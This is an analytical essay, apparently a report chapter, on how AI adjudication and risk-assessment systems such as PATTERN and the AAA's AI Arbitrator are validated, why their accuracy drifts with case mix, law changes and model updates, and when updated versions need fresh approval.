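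Most counties are small, so their estimates of a tool's accuracy are imprecise. Suppose a county follows 500 people after their release, 50 of them are arrested again, and the AUC is 0.65. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.56 to 0.74. If the developers had reported 0.70, the county could not tell whether the tool performed worse there, equally well or slightly better. Precision depends more on the number of new arrests than on the number of people followed. The PATTERN review included 5,157 women but recorded only 102 new arrests of women for violence in the first year. Its interval for that AUC was 0.716 to 0.804, compared with 0.745 to 0.756 for men's general reoffending.

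A county also has outcome data only for defendants its judges release. Suppose that 100 defendants have the highest score and that 40 of them would commit an offence if released. Using information the score leaves out, the judge detains 50 defendants, including 30 of those 40. Only ten of the 50 people released then offend, or 20%. In a local validation, the tool would appear to have predicted twice the actual risk, although the score was right about the whole group. A larger sample would not help, because the detained defendants differ from those released. PATTERN is easier to check because most federal prisoners are eventually released.

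Differences in definitions can also change the result. One county may count every missed hearing, while another counts only those that lead to a warrant. One may follow people until trial, while another stops after six months. An AUC of 0.65 in one county and 0.70 in the other might then reflect differences in record-keeping. To learn whether approval in one place carries over to another, a county has to use the developers' definitions, report the AUC with its interval, and show how often people with each score offended.

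### The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator

No statute required testing of the AI Arbitrator, so the American Arbitration Association designed its own approval process. It built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards. Developers then refined the system using expert-labelled examples and feedback from construction specialists. According to the association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a presentation for the United Nations' trade law commission, the association also evaluated the system against completed cases before launch. The benchmark was "human parity", meaning performance as good as a person's.

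Completed cases are a sensible choice because each comes with an arbitrator's answer, but matching that answer shows agreement with only one arbitrator. If two experienced arbitrators would reach the same result on 85% of such files, a system that matched the original award 85% of the time would be doing as well as a second arbitrator, and a score of 95% might mean that the awards were in its training data. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing how often arbitrators agree with each other and whether the test cases were kept out of the training set. The presentation describes the method but doesn't give a score or either of these facts.

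Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, points out that arbitration awards are often confidential, so a collection of them may be incomplete or selective, and a system trained on it may repeat its assumptions about liability or damages. If the system were tested against other awards from the same collection, it would score higher for repeating those assumptions.

#### How a case proceeds

Both parties must opt in, or the dispute goes to ordinary arbitration. They upload their arguments and evidence, and the software summarises each side's claims for the parties to confirm or correct. The software then sets out the key issues for a human arbitrator to review, analyses them, and drafts an award for the arbitrator to edit and issue.

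The AI Arbitrator checks its summaries with the parties, a useful step that few judges with a busy list could offer. This guards against a misread invoice or an overlooked claim, but not against bad reasoning. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page explains that the parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award. Only the association and its arbitrators can tell how often the arbitrator changed the result, which is a separate question from whether the arbitrator would have caught a mistake.

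#### Speed, cost and correctness

The same page advertises cost savings of 35–45% and resolution 20–25% faster. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The savings were already being reported by then, so they could not have come from finished cases. Akin Gump attributed them to trials of the system.

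The association has also forecast that a typical small case, which used to take 60 to 75 days, would take 30 to 45. That is a cut of 40–50%, about twice the advertised time saving. Both figures may be honest estimates of slightly different things, but neither was measured from cases that real parties brought and lost.

The savings are reported without an accuracy figure. In the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* in May 2026, a supporter of the project answered "I do not know" to the question of whether AI can already decide any type of arbitral dispute, and said the only way to find out was to try. The essay adds that courts could follow only with proof that AI judges get the right result.

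Court challenges are unlikely to supply that proof. American courts can set aside an arbitral award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, misbehaved or was biased, but they generally cannot examine the reasoning. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubted that even an invented citation would be enough on its own to set aside an award. The absence of challenges is therefore very weak evidence that awards were right.

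The arbitrators' edits would be more informative. The association lists them among the ways it continues to review the system, and the law firm Travers Smith suggested that parties would like to know, case by case, whether the human had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. A useful report would separate changes to the wording, the sum awarded and the winner. Arbitrators who had not seen the AI's draft would still need to check the results, since a draft may go unedited because it was good or because nobody read it closely.

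#### Scope and case numbers

In the spring of 2026, the American Arbitration Association's system still handled only two-party construction disputes without a hearing. The association has since opened it to commercial disputes of the same form. *AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes a January update that lets respondents file a reply in support of a counterclaim, and the association has also published notes for release 1.6. Under the terms of the launch approval, a commercial case in the current release differs from the tested cases in both subject and software. The association says it can slow or pause the expansion if it sees problems.

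The product page doesn't give the number of cases or awards. *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, an American Arbitration Association podcast recorded at the launch, gives a rough idea of the likely scale. Frank Rossi, the association's chief operating officer, said it handles thousands of construction cases a year, hundreds of them without hearings. He also doubted that anybody wanted to be the first user, although he said he would have framed the first award.

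If the parties in 30 such cases opted in over a year, and a thorough check found no serious error in any of the awards, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The cases would also be small ones in which both sides were comfortable with AI. Starting with few cases is reasonable because it limits the harm, but the association will need either several years or a large set of test cases before it can say much about correctness. It will have to start counting again as it moves into commercial disputes, because they are a new kind of case.

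### Does stricter vetting predict better performance?

Known faults are a poor measure of whether careful expert vetting reduces mistakes, because these systems do different jobs and have had different amounts of official review. PATTERN had an outside committee, public comment and published reports, and its four official reviews found scoring errors and racial differences. The AI Arbitrator had a private evaluation, and the lack of a comparable public list of faults does not show that private evaluation works better.

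A direct comparison of expert vetting with later accuracy would need many systems that do the same kind of work, a score for how strictly experts vetted each one, and a later measure of errors on a random sample of real cases. These histories don't provide such data. The study would also have to account for agencies rejecting the candidates that do worst in vetting. Suppose that vetting scores and later accuracy have a correlation of 0.5 across all candidate systems, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and that both follow a bell curve. If agencies adopt only the top tenth by vetting score, the correlation among the adopted systems falls to about 0.23. A researcher who looked only at systems in use could conclude that vetting hardly matters, even though most of its benefit came from keeping the other candidates out.

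PATTERN allows a narrower comparison, between one tool before and after a stricter check. Recomputing the scores from the underlying files exposed errors that consultation had not, and version 1.3 corrected them. The overprediction for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners persisted because the developers kept the same method and the same outcome measure, rearrest. The improvement was modest and comes from a single tool, but it suggests that an agency should care less about how many experts approved a system than about what those experts recalculated.

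### Why known failures are a biased sample

A fault becomes a known failure only if someone looks for it, recognises it and publishes it. For example, a prison tool might have four serious faults and a legally required annual review that finds and publishes 90% of them. A private system might have 20 serious faults, of which outsiders hear about 10%. The public record would then show about four failures for the prison tool and two for the private system, although the private system has five times as many faults.

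How likely people are to notice a fault depends on the type of decision. If PATTERN rates a man as low risk and police arrest him within the year, the arrest record contradicts the rating. But no later event reveals the right sum when an arbitrator awards a builder $40,000 too little, or the right outcome when the agency refuses the warehouse worker's claim because its system misread her doctor's letter. She may believe the refusal and go back to work in pain, and the agency will count her case as closed.

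News stories also overstate the share of systems that fail badly, because journalists are more likely to cover a tool that wrongly keeps people in prison than one that works well for ten years. At the same time, they miss most individual errors. An agency therefore can't judge its own system from news coverage, but it can check a random sample of the system's decisions, including those nobody has complained about.

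## Why does performance change when the software stays the same?

An AI adjudicator's error rate can double even if the agency keeps the same model, instructions, reference material and settings. The error rate measures how the system performs on a particular stream of cases under the law at a particular time, and both the cases and the law can change. Supplier updates can also change performance.

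### Separating the cases from the right answers

Let *x* stand for everything in a claimant's file and *y* for the correct result. At time *t*, the joint distribution Pₜ(x, y) gives the probability that a claim arrives with file *x* and that *y* is the right answer to it. It splits into two factors:

Pₜ(x, y) = Pₜ(x) × Pₜ(y | x)

Pₜ(x) is the case mix, or how common each kind of file is. Pₜ(y | x) is the probability that a given result is correct for a given file. It is a probability because two claimants can have identical files even though the condition of their backs differs. This probability changes when the law changes, but it can also change under the same law. If doctors start writing "at most twenty minutes" for any patient who asks, the warehouse worker's letter becomes weaker evidence, even though the thirty-minute rule has not changed.

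Leaving aside random variation in its output, a frozen system gives the same answer to the same file every time. Write eₜ(x) for the chance that this answer is wrong at time *t*. The overall error rate is then Eₜ = Σ Pₜ(x) eₜ(x), summed over all possible files, and its change from approval (time 0) to some later date (time 1) is

E₁ − E₀ = Σ [P₁(x) − P₀(x)] e₀(x) + Σ P₁(x) [e₁(x) − e₀(x)]

The part before the plus sign is the effect of receiving different files. The part after it is the effect of the right answers changing for the files the agency now receives.

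### When harder cases arrive

Suppose the agency's system gets 2% of simple claims wrong, where the doctor's letter and the form agree, and 12% of complex ones, where they conflict. At approval, complex claims make up 10% of the caseload, so the total error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. Three years later they make up 40%, and the rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%. In a caseload of 50,000, the number of wrong decisions rises from 1,500 to 3,000. The warehouse worker, whose claim is complex, faces the same 12% risk as before, but more claimants now face it too.

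Performance may change because the mix of claims changes, for reasons unrelated to AI. A wave of warehouse closures could bring in more people with long medical histories. The agency could also change the mix by moving easy claims to a separate fast track, leaving the system with mostly hard ones.

A change in the mix of cases can even reverse the comparison that the approval was based on. Suppose the agency's officers wrongly decide 3% of simple claims and 8% of complex ones.

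| | Complex claims are 10% of the caseload | Complex claims are 40% of the caseload |
|---|---|---|
| System decides everything | 3.0% wrong | 6.0% wrong |
| Officers decide everything | 3.5% wrong | 5.0% wrong |
| System takes simple claims, officers take complex ones | 2.6% wrong | 4.4% wrong |

The system would rightly pass Volokh's test against the average officer in the first year and rightly fail it in the fourth, though neither the software nor the officers had changed. The officers were always better at complex claims, which made up a larger share of the work by the fourth year. If the agency had asked for results by type of claim as well as the average, it could have assigned complex claims to officers and the rest to the system from the start, and had fewer errors in both years.

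### When the right answer changes

Now suppose parliament lowers the limit, so that the benefit goes only to people who cannot stand for more than fifteen minutes. If the warehouse worker can stand for twenty, she no longer qualifies, even though her file has not changed. If 4% of claimants can stand for between fifteen and thirty minutes, a system that still applies the old limit will get nearly all of their claims wrong, and its error rate will rise from 3% to about 6.8% on the day the amendment takes effect.

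That increase is about as large as the one from harder cases, but sending complex claims to officers would do little to reduce it, because many of the affected claims are simple. The new errors are all wrongful grants among about 2,000 claims a year, and the agency could find most of them by searching for the standing time.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German tenant who objects by email to a landlord's notice of termination. Section 574b of the German Civil Code required a written objection until the end of 2024, but has allowed objections by email since January 1, 2025. A language model whose training ended before the amendment may side with the landlord while citing the right section, so a reviewer who checks only the section number will miss the error.

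Prior and colleagues used a language model to help write 312 questions of this kind, which experts then validated. When answering from memory, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did badly on amendments made after their training. Their answers improved substantially when the researchers supplied the version of the statute in force on the date of the facts. Newer models have presumably seen the 2025 amendments, but each has its own training cutoff.

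Letting a model search the web was a less dependable fix, because the model tended to apply new law even to old facts. In one of the questions, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. That was unlawful then, but an amendment of August 2017 would have allowed it. A benefit agency with a backlog will be deciding some claims under the old rule and some under the new one for months after an amendment. Replacing the old text with the new one in the system's reference material would therefore correct the errors in newer claims but cause errors in older ones.

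Laws change often enough to matter over the life of an approval. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) reports that 50.7% of 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts, some dating back to 1935, cite at least one provision that has since changed or disappeared. The share was highest in the Supreme Court (67.1%) and lowest in a specialised appeal court established in 2016 (23.3%). Half of the cases from the 2010s cited a section whose text changed within five years.

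Not every amendment changes the result. The same researchers gave 13 models either the law in force when the court decided or today's text, and graded the answers out of ten on the rubric of the Thai bar examination. On the 428 questions where the rule itself had changed, using today's text lowered scores by 0.45 points on average. On 331 where only the wording had changed, it did not lower scores. On questions about repealed law, scores fell by 0.79 points. The experiment applied new text to old disputes, the reverse of what an outdated system does, but the finding about which amendments matter should carry over. Counting amendments will overstate the danger, so an agency needs someone to read each one and work out which claims it affects.

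### Older models on newer cases

Researchers can measure drift more directly by training a model on old cases and testing it on later ones, and by 2024 they had found it this way several times. ChronosLex, a study that Prior and colleagues summarise, showed that models trained to classify older legal texts did substantially worse on later ones. *ECtHR-PCR* (2024) reported that the performance of software for finding relevant precedents of the European Court of Human Rights declined between 2018 and 2022, more than that of plain keyword search, because later judgments increasingly cited cases that had not existed when the software was trained.

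Santosh and Vuong (2025), in *LexTempus*, trained one small GPT-2 model on older European case law and another on an equal amount of more recent case law, to rule out the possibility that newer training sets help only because they are bigger. The model trained on recent cases was better at predicting the text of later judgments, and every model they tried did worse as the test judgments became more recent. However, predicting the next word of a judgment is a very different task from deciding a claim.

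The largest recent test of outcome prediction, Ovcharov's *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), used 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: before the war (2008–13), after the annexation of Crimea (2014–21) and during the full-scale invasion (2022–26). Each model predicted from the court's statement of the facts whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it. The scores below are for the larger of two general-purpose models, on a scale of 0 to 100 that weights the three outcomes equally.

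| Training cases | Score on 2008–13 cases | Score on 2022–26 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–13 | 68.2 | 41.0 |
| 2022–26 | 68.6 | 59.1 |

The model with pre-war training lost 27.2 points on wartime cases. About 18 of those points reflect outdated training. The other nine or so reflect cases that are harder for any such model, since even the model trained on wartime cases scored only 59.1 on them. When Ovcharov continued training a pre-war model on the later periods in date order, its wartime score rose by 19 points, close to the 18-point estimate.

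The model trained on wartime cases did as well on pre-war cases as the model trained on pre-war cases. Ovcharov's explanation is that law mostly accumulates. Courts in 2024 still applied the old civil code alongside the new wartime rules, so a model can learn both from recent decisions but only the old code from decisions made in 2010.

An agency shouldn't expect its own system to lose 27 points, because few countries go through what Ukraine's courts did, and the models were small and could read only a few hundred words of each case. A much simpler classifier, which weighs the words in a decision, beat them in every period. But it also lost 27.9 points between the pre-war and wartime cases, according to *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), an earlier paper by Ovcharov. Choosing a better type of model does not seem to eliminate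 the problem.

An overall score may also hide a system's failure to adapt to a change in the law. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five prediction models on 31 kinds of statutory amendment, such as widening an offence or adding a condition. Without real judgments under the amended statutes, it used logic to determine whether each amendment should change the result in a given case. The models were reliable when the result should stay the same but struggled when it should change. Large language models adapted better only when the amendment altered the length of a sentence. In the benefit agency, a system that ignored the new fifteen-minute limit would still decide about 93% of claims correctly, which might reassure someone who checked only casually.

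### Officials change how much they rely on the system

When officials use scores, recommendations or drafts, the result depends on the officials as well as the software. Kentucky made a pretrial risk score mandatory in 2011, and the law professor Megan Stevenson studied what judges did with it. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among people the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

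These are release rates, not error rates, so they don't show whether the judges' decisions got worse. Other things may also have changed in Kentucky over those years, including the mix of defendants. But the state's stated aim was to reduce the number of people in jail, and anyone evaluating the tool in late 2011 would have credited it with more than twice the effect it had four years later.

Kentucky's judges were not unusual. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which also covers Virginia, found that many judges ignore the recommendations that come with risk scores. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically, to manage competing pressures. If that is typical, a judge's reliance on a score will vary with the politics of the courthouse even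 when the score's accuracy stays the same.

Officers can rely on a system too much or too little. Suppose a system recommends the wrong result in 1,500 of 50,000 claims and officers at first correct half of these, which leaves 750 wrong decisions. If the officers come to trust the system and correct only one in ten, 1,350 wrong decisions remain. If a newspaper story instead makes them so suspicious that they wrongly override 5% of the good recommendations, they add 2,425 errors of their own. Distrust does more damage here because a fairly accurate system makes many more good recommendations that officers could wrongly override than bad ones they could fail to correct.

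### Litigants learn what the system rewards

Claimants and their advisers also adapt. Suppose that at approval, 1,000 claims a year contain a certain phrase about back pain, and 900 of them are valid. The system has learned to grant them all, so it makes 100 mistakes. Then people learn about the phrase, and 500 with invalid claims add it to their forms. The system now makes 600 mistakes. In the notation above, both factors have changed: files with the phrase are more common, and each is less likely to deserve a grant. PATTERN's points for completed prison courses could become less predictive in the same way.

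Volokh uses the term "glitch exploiting" for deliberately taking advantage of an AI judge's flaws. The AI may have learned to rely on something irrelevant, such as words that happened to go with success in past cases, and litigants who find out can write their submissions to match. He points out that people exploit human judges too, as when lawyers play on a judge's known sympathies or a client hires an advocate the judge likes. He worries more about software because a trick that works on a widely used program could win cases across a whole jurisdiction, rather than only those before one judge. Using several different programs would reduce the gain, but one of them might still decide a large share of the cases.

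Rich litigants would probably find the judging program's faults first. They already pay for mock juries, and Volokh expects they would test thousands of versions of an argument on the program if anyone could run it. That could introduce a bias that the experts could not have seen at approval, because nobody had started looking for the faults.

Claimants can also adapt to the system without cheating. If an advice centre tells them to state how long they can stand and what happens when they try, the system gets better information and may make fewer mistakes. When an agency notices that the wording of claims has changed, it has to check whether the new statements are true before treating them as abuse.

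### Past decisions become part of later cases

A system's earlier decisions may become part of the data it uses later. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,000 people and all of them apply again. If the form records earlier refusals and the system counts them against applicants, it might refuse 15% of this group the second time, compared with 3% of similar people with no earlier refusals. That would be 150 repeated mistakes instead of 30. The second refusal would also go on file, putting a third application at a further disadvantage.

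Criminal courts could produce a similar loop without anyone retraining the system. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, the defendant may lose a job and a flat. If that makes another arrest more likely, the longer record raises the next score, and the original score will seem to have been right.

However, retraining can make the problem worse. If the agency trains a new system on its closed files, every unchallenged mistake will count as a correct answer. The new system could then appear excellent because it agrees almost perfectly with the old one.

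It is hard to say how large these effects are in adjudication. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists feedback between people and AI, shifting data, and users who adapt to a system's outputs among the reasons why tests before launch cannot predict later behaviour. But it is a position paper about AI in general and doesn't measure feedback in a court or a benefit agency. The loop through recorded refusals, at least, is easy to break by keeping the refusal field out of the system's input.

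### Holding the law still

An AI adjudicator might also keep the law from developing. This would be hard to detect because its measured accuracy would not change.

Much law changes because individual officers start to decide cases differently. Suppose ten of the agency's hundred officers begin to accept that a person who can stand for half an hour only "on a good day" cannot really stand that long, and they grant about 100 of the 1,000 such claims made each year. Claimants refused by other officers can cite those grants, and a tribunal then has to decide which reading is right. A single system approved when the strict reading was usual would refuse all 1,000 claims, and it would have no errors when measured against that reading. Refused claimants would have no favourable decisions to cite, and a tribunal might take the identical refusals as a sign that the point is settled.

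One reply is that claimants can still appeal and parliament can still legislate. Under the old arrangement, the worker's benefit would also have depended on which officer opened her file, which is a poor way to develop the law. Once somebody decides to change the software, that is easier than changing a hundred people's habits, because one edit to the instructions would apply the generous reading to every claim the next morning.

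Someone has to decide whether a legal standard should change, and when a single system handles the claims, fewer people have a reason to raise the question. This matters little for a numerical limit, which only the legislature would change, but more for words such as "reasonable", whose meaning courts work out case by case. An agency would do well to keep sending some claims that involve such words to people who are free to disagree with the system.

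### Old errors that come to light late

An error that an agency discovers in the third year may have been there since the first day. PATTERN's scoring mistakes and its overprediction for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners were both present from the start and were not caused by drift.

Outdated law can mislead in the same way. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI products on Indian contract law. GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions in two sets on settled principles, but only seven of ten in a set on specific relief, which covers remedies such as ordering someone to perform a contract. India had amended that law in 2018, and the wrong answers tended to follow pre-amendment reasoning. Perplexity's model got six of the ten right, and Meta AI got five. A score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 93%, and the subject may be harder.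 But GPT-5.2 came out years after the amendment. An agency that approved it after testing it on settled law, and later noticed the old reasoning, might blame a change in the law even though the fault was present at approval and the test missed it.

A rising number of known errors is not evidence of drift, because checking more decisions uncovers more errors. If an agency checks 200 decisions in one year and finds six mistakes, then checks 2,000 the next year and finds 60, the error rate is 3% in both years. Sorting errors by the date of the decision is more informative than sorting them by the date of discovery. If wrong decisions of a certain kind begin abruptly in the month of an amendment, the amendment probably caused them. If they are spread evenly back to the launch, the system was already making them when the experts approved it.

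Harder cases fall in between, because a change in case mix exposes more people to faults the system already had. For example, the system might mishandle about 100 claims a year involving the unusual illness that a random panel test would probably miss, which is few enough to escape notice. If an epidemic makes the illness ten times as common, the system will mishandle about 1,000. The increase is drift, but people whose claims were mishandled before the epidemic were wronged too, and an agency that looks back only to its start will leave them out.

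## When does an updated system need fresh approval?

An agency's letter approving an AI adjudicator may include only the product's name, even though the experts examined just one version. The agency therefore needs a rule for deciding which later changes the approval covers.

### What can change under one name

Some model names refer to one dated snapshot, while others refer to whichever snapshot is newest. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a model called "chat-latest" that the company regularly replaces under the same name. An agency can avoid these replacements by using a dated name, but suppliers sometimes alter a model without changing its name. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. That advice would have applied to an agency that scans doctors'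 letters. Although the fix was an improvement, it could have changed how the system read the warehouse worker's "twenty minutes".

The agency's edits to the instructions can matter as much as a new model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three products that write doctors' notes, in which a second model checked suspected errors in the notes. Changing only the checking model's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

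Adding one tribunal ruling to the legal material that a system retrieves can change the result of every claim that raises the same point. The agency wants this if the ruling is binding, but it would have to undo the change if a higher court overturned the ruling.

Settings include the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, so an agency whose experts approved an earlier model at a low temperature could not keep that setting. OpenAI also runs safety checks on some of GPT-6 Astra's work that can stop a conversation for review. If a check like this reacted to descriptions of violence, it might interrupt claims from assault victims, and the agency would see delays rather than errors in its decisions.

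Other changes should not affect the system's decisions. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said that the model was unchanged. The agency can check such a claim with little effort by rerunning its reference cases, a fixed set that experts have already decided.

### DNA software that kept its name

Criminal courts have already had trouble with approvals that attach to a program's name rather than to a particular version of its code. When a sample contains several people's DNA, forensic laboratories use software to calculate how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. New York City's medical examiner's office wrote one such program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. A state commission approved it in 2010, and many judges admitted its results. After the office began using the program in 2011, it changed the code to leave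 some of the DNA data out of the calculation under certain conditions. The change came to light in *United States v. Johnson*, a federal case, after a judge ordered the office to disclose the source code in 2016 and a defence expert read it. The office stood by its results, but the program had been used in casework for five years before the argument about whether the change mattered began.

Courts in several countries have accepted STRmix, a competing program. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding fault in it had affected the figures in 60 criminal cases. A fault like that exists in only some versions, so a court has to know which version the laboratory used before it can tell whether a conviction is affected.

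### Posner and Saran's appeal experiment

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* gives some idea of how much a version change can matter in judging. They gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had already given to 31 US federal judges.

The appeal was based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding and abetting crimes committed by forces he supplied. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

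Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant's character in a two-by-two design. Half of the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction because it did not require this proof from the prosecution. The other half received one that required the proof and so supported reversal. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The researchers treated the precedent as legally relevant and the defendant's character as irrelevant.

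The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic man. Precedent had no statistically significant effect on them, and the estimate went in the wrong direction.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each combination of sympathy and precedent, 100 times in all. It upheld the conviction in 49 of the 50 runs in which precedent supported doing so, and about 22 percentage points less often when precedent supported reversal. Whether the defendant was sympathetic made a difference of about six points, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o differed most from the judges when the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported his conviction. It upheld the conviction every time, while 40% of the judges did.

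GPT-4o still upheld roughly three-quarters of the convictions that it should have reversed under precedent. Posner and Saran suspect that it is biased towards upholding convictions, perhaps because most real appeals fail. Its decisions were affected by precedent but not by sympathy, which made them more like those of 91 law students who had decided the same case than those of the judges.

#### The fourteen replications

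Posner and Saran then repeated the experiment 14 times, using seven models at two temperatures each. In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant effect in the expected direction.

| Model | Temperatures | Long documents | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 and 1.0 | Summarised | Yes | No | Students |
| o4-mini | 0.7 and 1.0 | Summarised | Yes | No | Students |
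| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 and 1.0 | Summarised | Yes | No | Students |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7 and 1.0 | In full | Yes | Reversed at 0.7, none at 1.0 | Students |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.7 and 1.0 | In full | Yes | No | Students |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.7 and 1.0 | In full | Yes | Yes | Students |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7 and 1.0 | In full | Reversed at 0.7, yes at 1.0 | None at 0.7, yes at 1.0 | Judges |

Twelve of the 14 replications were closer to the students than to the judges, and both exceptions used GPT-4.1. But several newer models showed a sympathy effect that GPT-4o had not shown. An agency that had approved GPT-4o partly because it ignored the parties' characters could have lost that by switching to Llama 4 Scout.

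Changing the temperature alone altered GPT-4.1's behaviour. At 0.7 it tended to do the opposite of what precedent indicated, and at 1.0 it followed precedent but was also influenced by sympathy. With only 25 runs per combination, some of this may be noise. Changing the instructions also affected GPT-4o. When Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no significant effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, precedent had a stronger effect and sympathy began to have one.

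The newer models that showed a sympathy effect read the whole file, but GPT-4o read summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because it could not take in so much text at once. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries removed subtle signs of sympathy, but this is doubtful because those signs appeared only in the agreed facts and the parties' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. The experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the documents, but for the agency's purposes a change to either is a change of version.

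#### What one simulated case can establish

The experiment is good evidence that a new model, instruction or setting can change what influences a decision. It can't show how often that happens in ordinary cases, because it used only one case, which concerned war crimes. The 100 runs measure how much one model varies, so they aren't equivalent to asking 100 independent judges. There were few human judges, and they had less than an hour.

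The experiment also doesn't show who judged better. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge who departed from it was not necessarily wrong, and remorse was arguably relevant to what the defendant had intended. Posner and Saran think the resemblance to students counts against GPT-4o, since few people would prefer students to professional judges. Their argument is weaker in a benefit agency, because a claimant is entitled to the thirty-minute rule whether or not the officer likes her.

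The accident case in *Silicon Formalism* is more reassuring, because there an upgrade would have removed a fault. One of the two states capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000. The human judges and GPT-4o tended to avoid the cap, while GPT-5 applied it whenever the law required. But the agency can't tell from a model's release date whether the next upgrade will remove a fault or add one.

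### Volokh's replacement schedule

Volokh would rerun the panel test every three years on whatever programs were available and replace the AI judge if a better one had appeared. He based the interval on how often people upgrade their computers and how often Microsoft releases a new version of Windows. Human judges need secure tenure so that they don't decide cases with their next job in mind, but he sees little reason to give software the same protection.

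The evaluators would serve for much longer, in staggered eighteen-year terms, because Volokh wants the courts to adapt to lasting changes in values without following every public panic about crime or terrorism. On a panel of ten, fewer than two members would leave in an average three-year period. He took the length from proposals for US Supreme Court term limits, and accepts that another might work as well.

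The long terms are the stronger part of this plan. A slowly changing panel applies a fairly stable standard, so the agency can compare one test with the next. Gradual turnover also brings in new readings of the law, which matters if a single system decides every claim. But suppliers would have years to learn what the same evaluators like to read.

The three-year interval fits the present market less well. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, followed by GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, GPT-6 Astra and, on September 29, 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol. These eight releases came about 60 days apart on average. At that rate, about 18 would appear between two of Volokh's tests.

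The agency doesn't have to adopt new releases, so their pace is not in itself an objection, but the approved model may be withdrawn before the next test. OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5 from its standard service on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after its release. An agency that had appointed GPT-5 for three years in August 2025 would lose it less than halfway through the term. GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months. Some models last longer, such as a GPT-4 snapshot from June 2023 that was available for 40 months, but the supplier decides how long to keep each one available.

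The law can also change during the three years between panel tests. If parliament introduced the fifteen-minute limit a month after one test, and the agency waited until the next to update the system, the system would apply the wrong limit for 35 months. Three years is a reasonable maximum time between full tests, but the agency also needs a rule for handling changes between them.

### Freezing the version

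The simplest rule is to leave the approved system unchanged. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend locking the full configuration of an AI model that grades clinical text before testing the model, and treating any supplier update as a new version even if the name stays the same. An agency that did this with its adjudicator could say exactly which version it had used on the warehouse worker's claim. It could also combine several years of error checks, because they would all concern the same version.

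Freezing an approved version preserves its faults and leaves its knowledge of the law increasingly out of date. If its instructions cause 1,000 wrong refusals a year, freezing it for three years results in 3,000. Few agencies could defend that to a tribunal once they knew about the fault.

Freezing a version also does not guarantee identical answers. Posner and Saran later repeated their 100 GPT-4o runs with the same seeds, the numbers meant to make a model's random choices repeatable. The overall effects of precedent and sympathy did not change significantly, but 24 of the 100 outcomes changed. Rerunning the warehouse worker's file might therefore turn her refusal into a grant, so the agency has to keep the original output as well as the version.

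A frozen version can also become unavailable. Posner and Saran used the May 13, 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed its shutdown date as October 23, 2026, the same as o4-mini's. The company's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. But OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4.1 on October 14, 2026, only three months before the shutdown date. When a model shuts down, so do any versions that customers have trained further on their own data.

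OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A model that the agency can download and run itself is safer. Llama 4 Scout is the only model in the table that its developer offers for download. The agency would then need its own hardware, engineers and security staff, and would have fewer models to choose from.

### Re-approving every change

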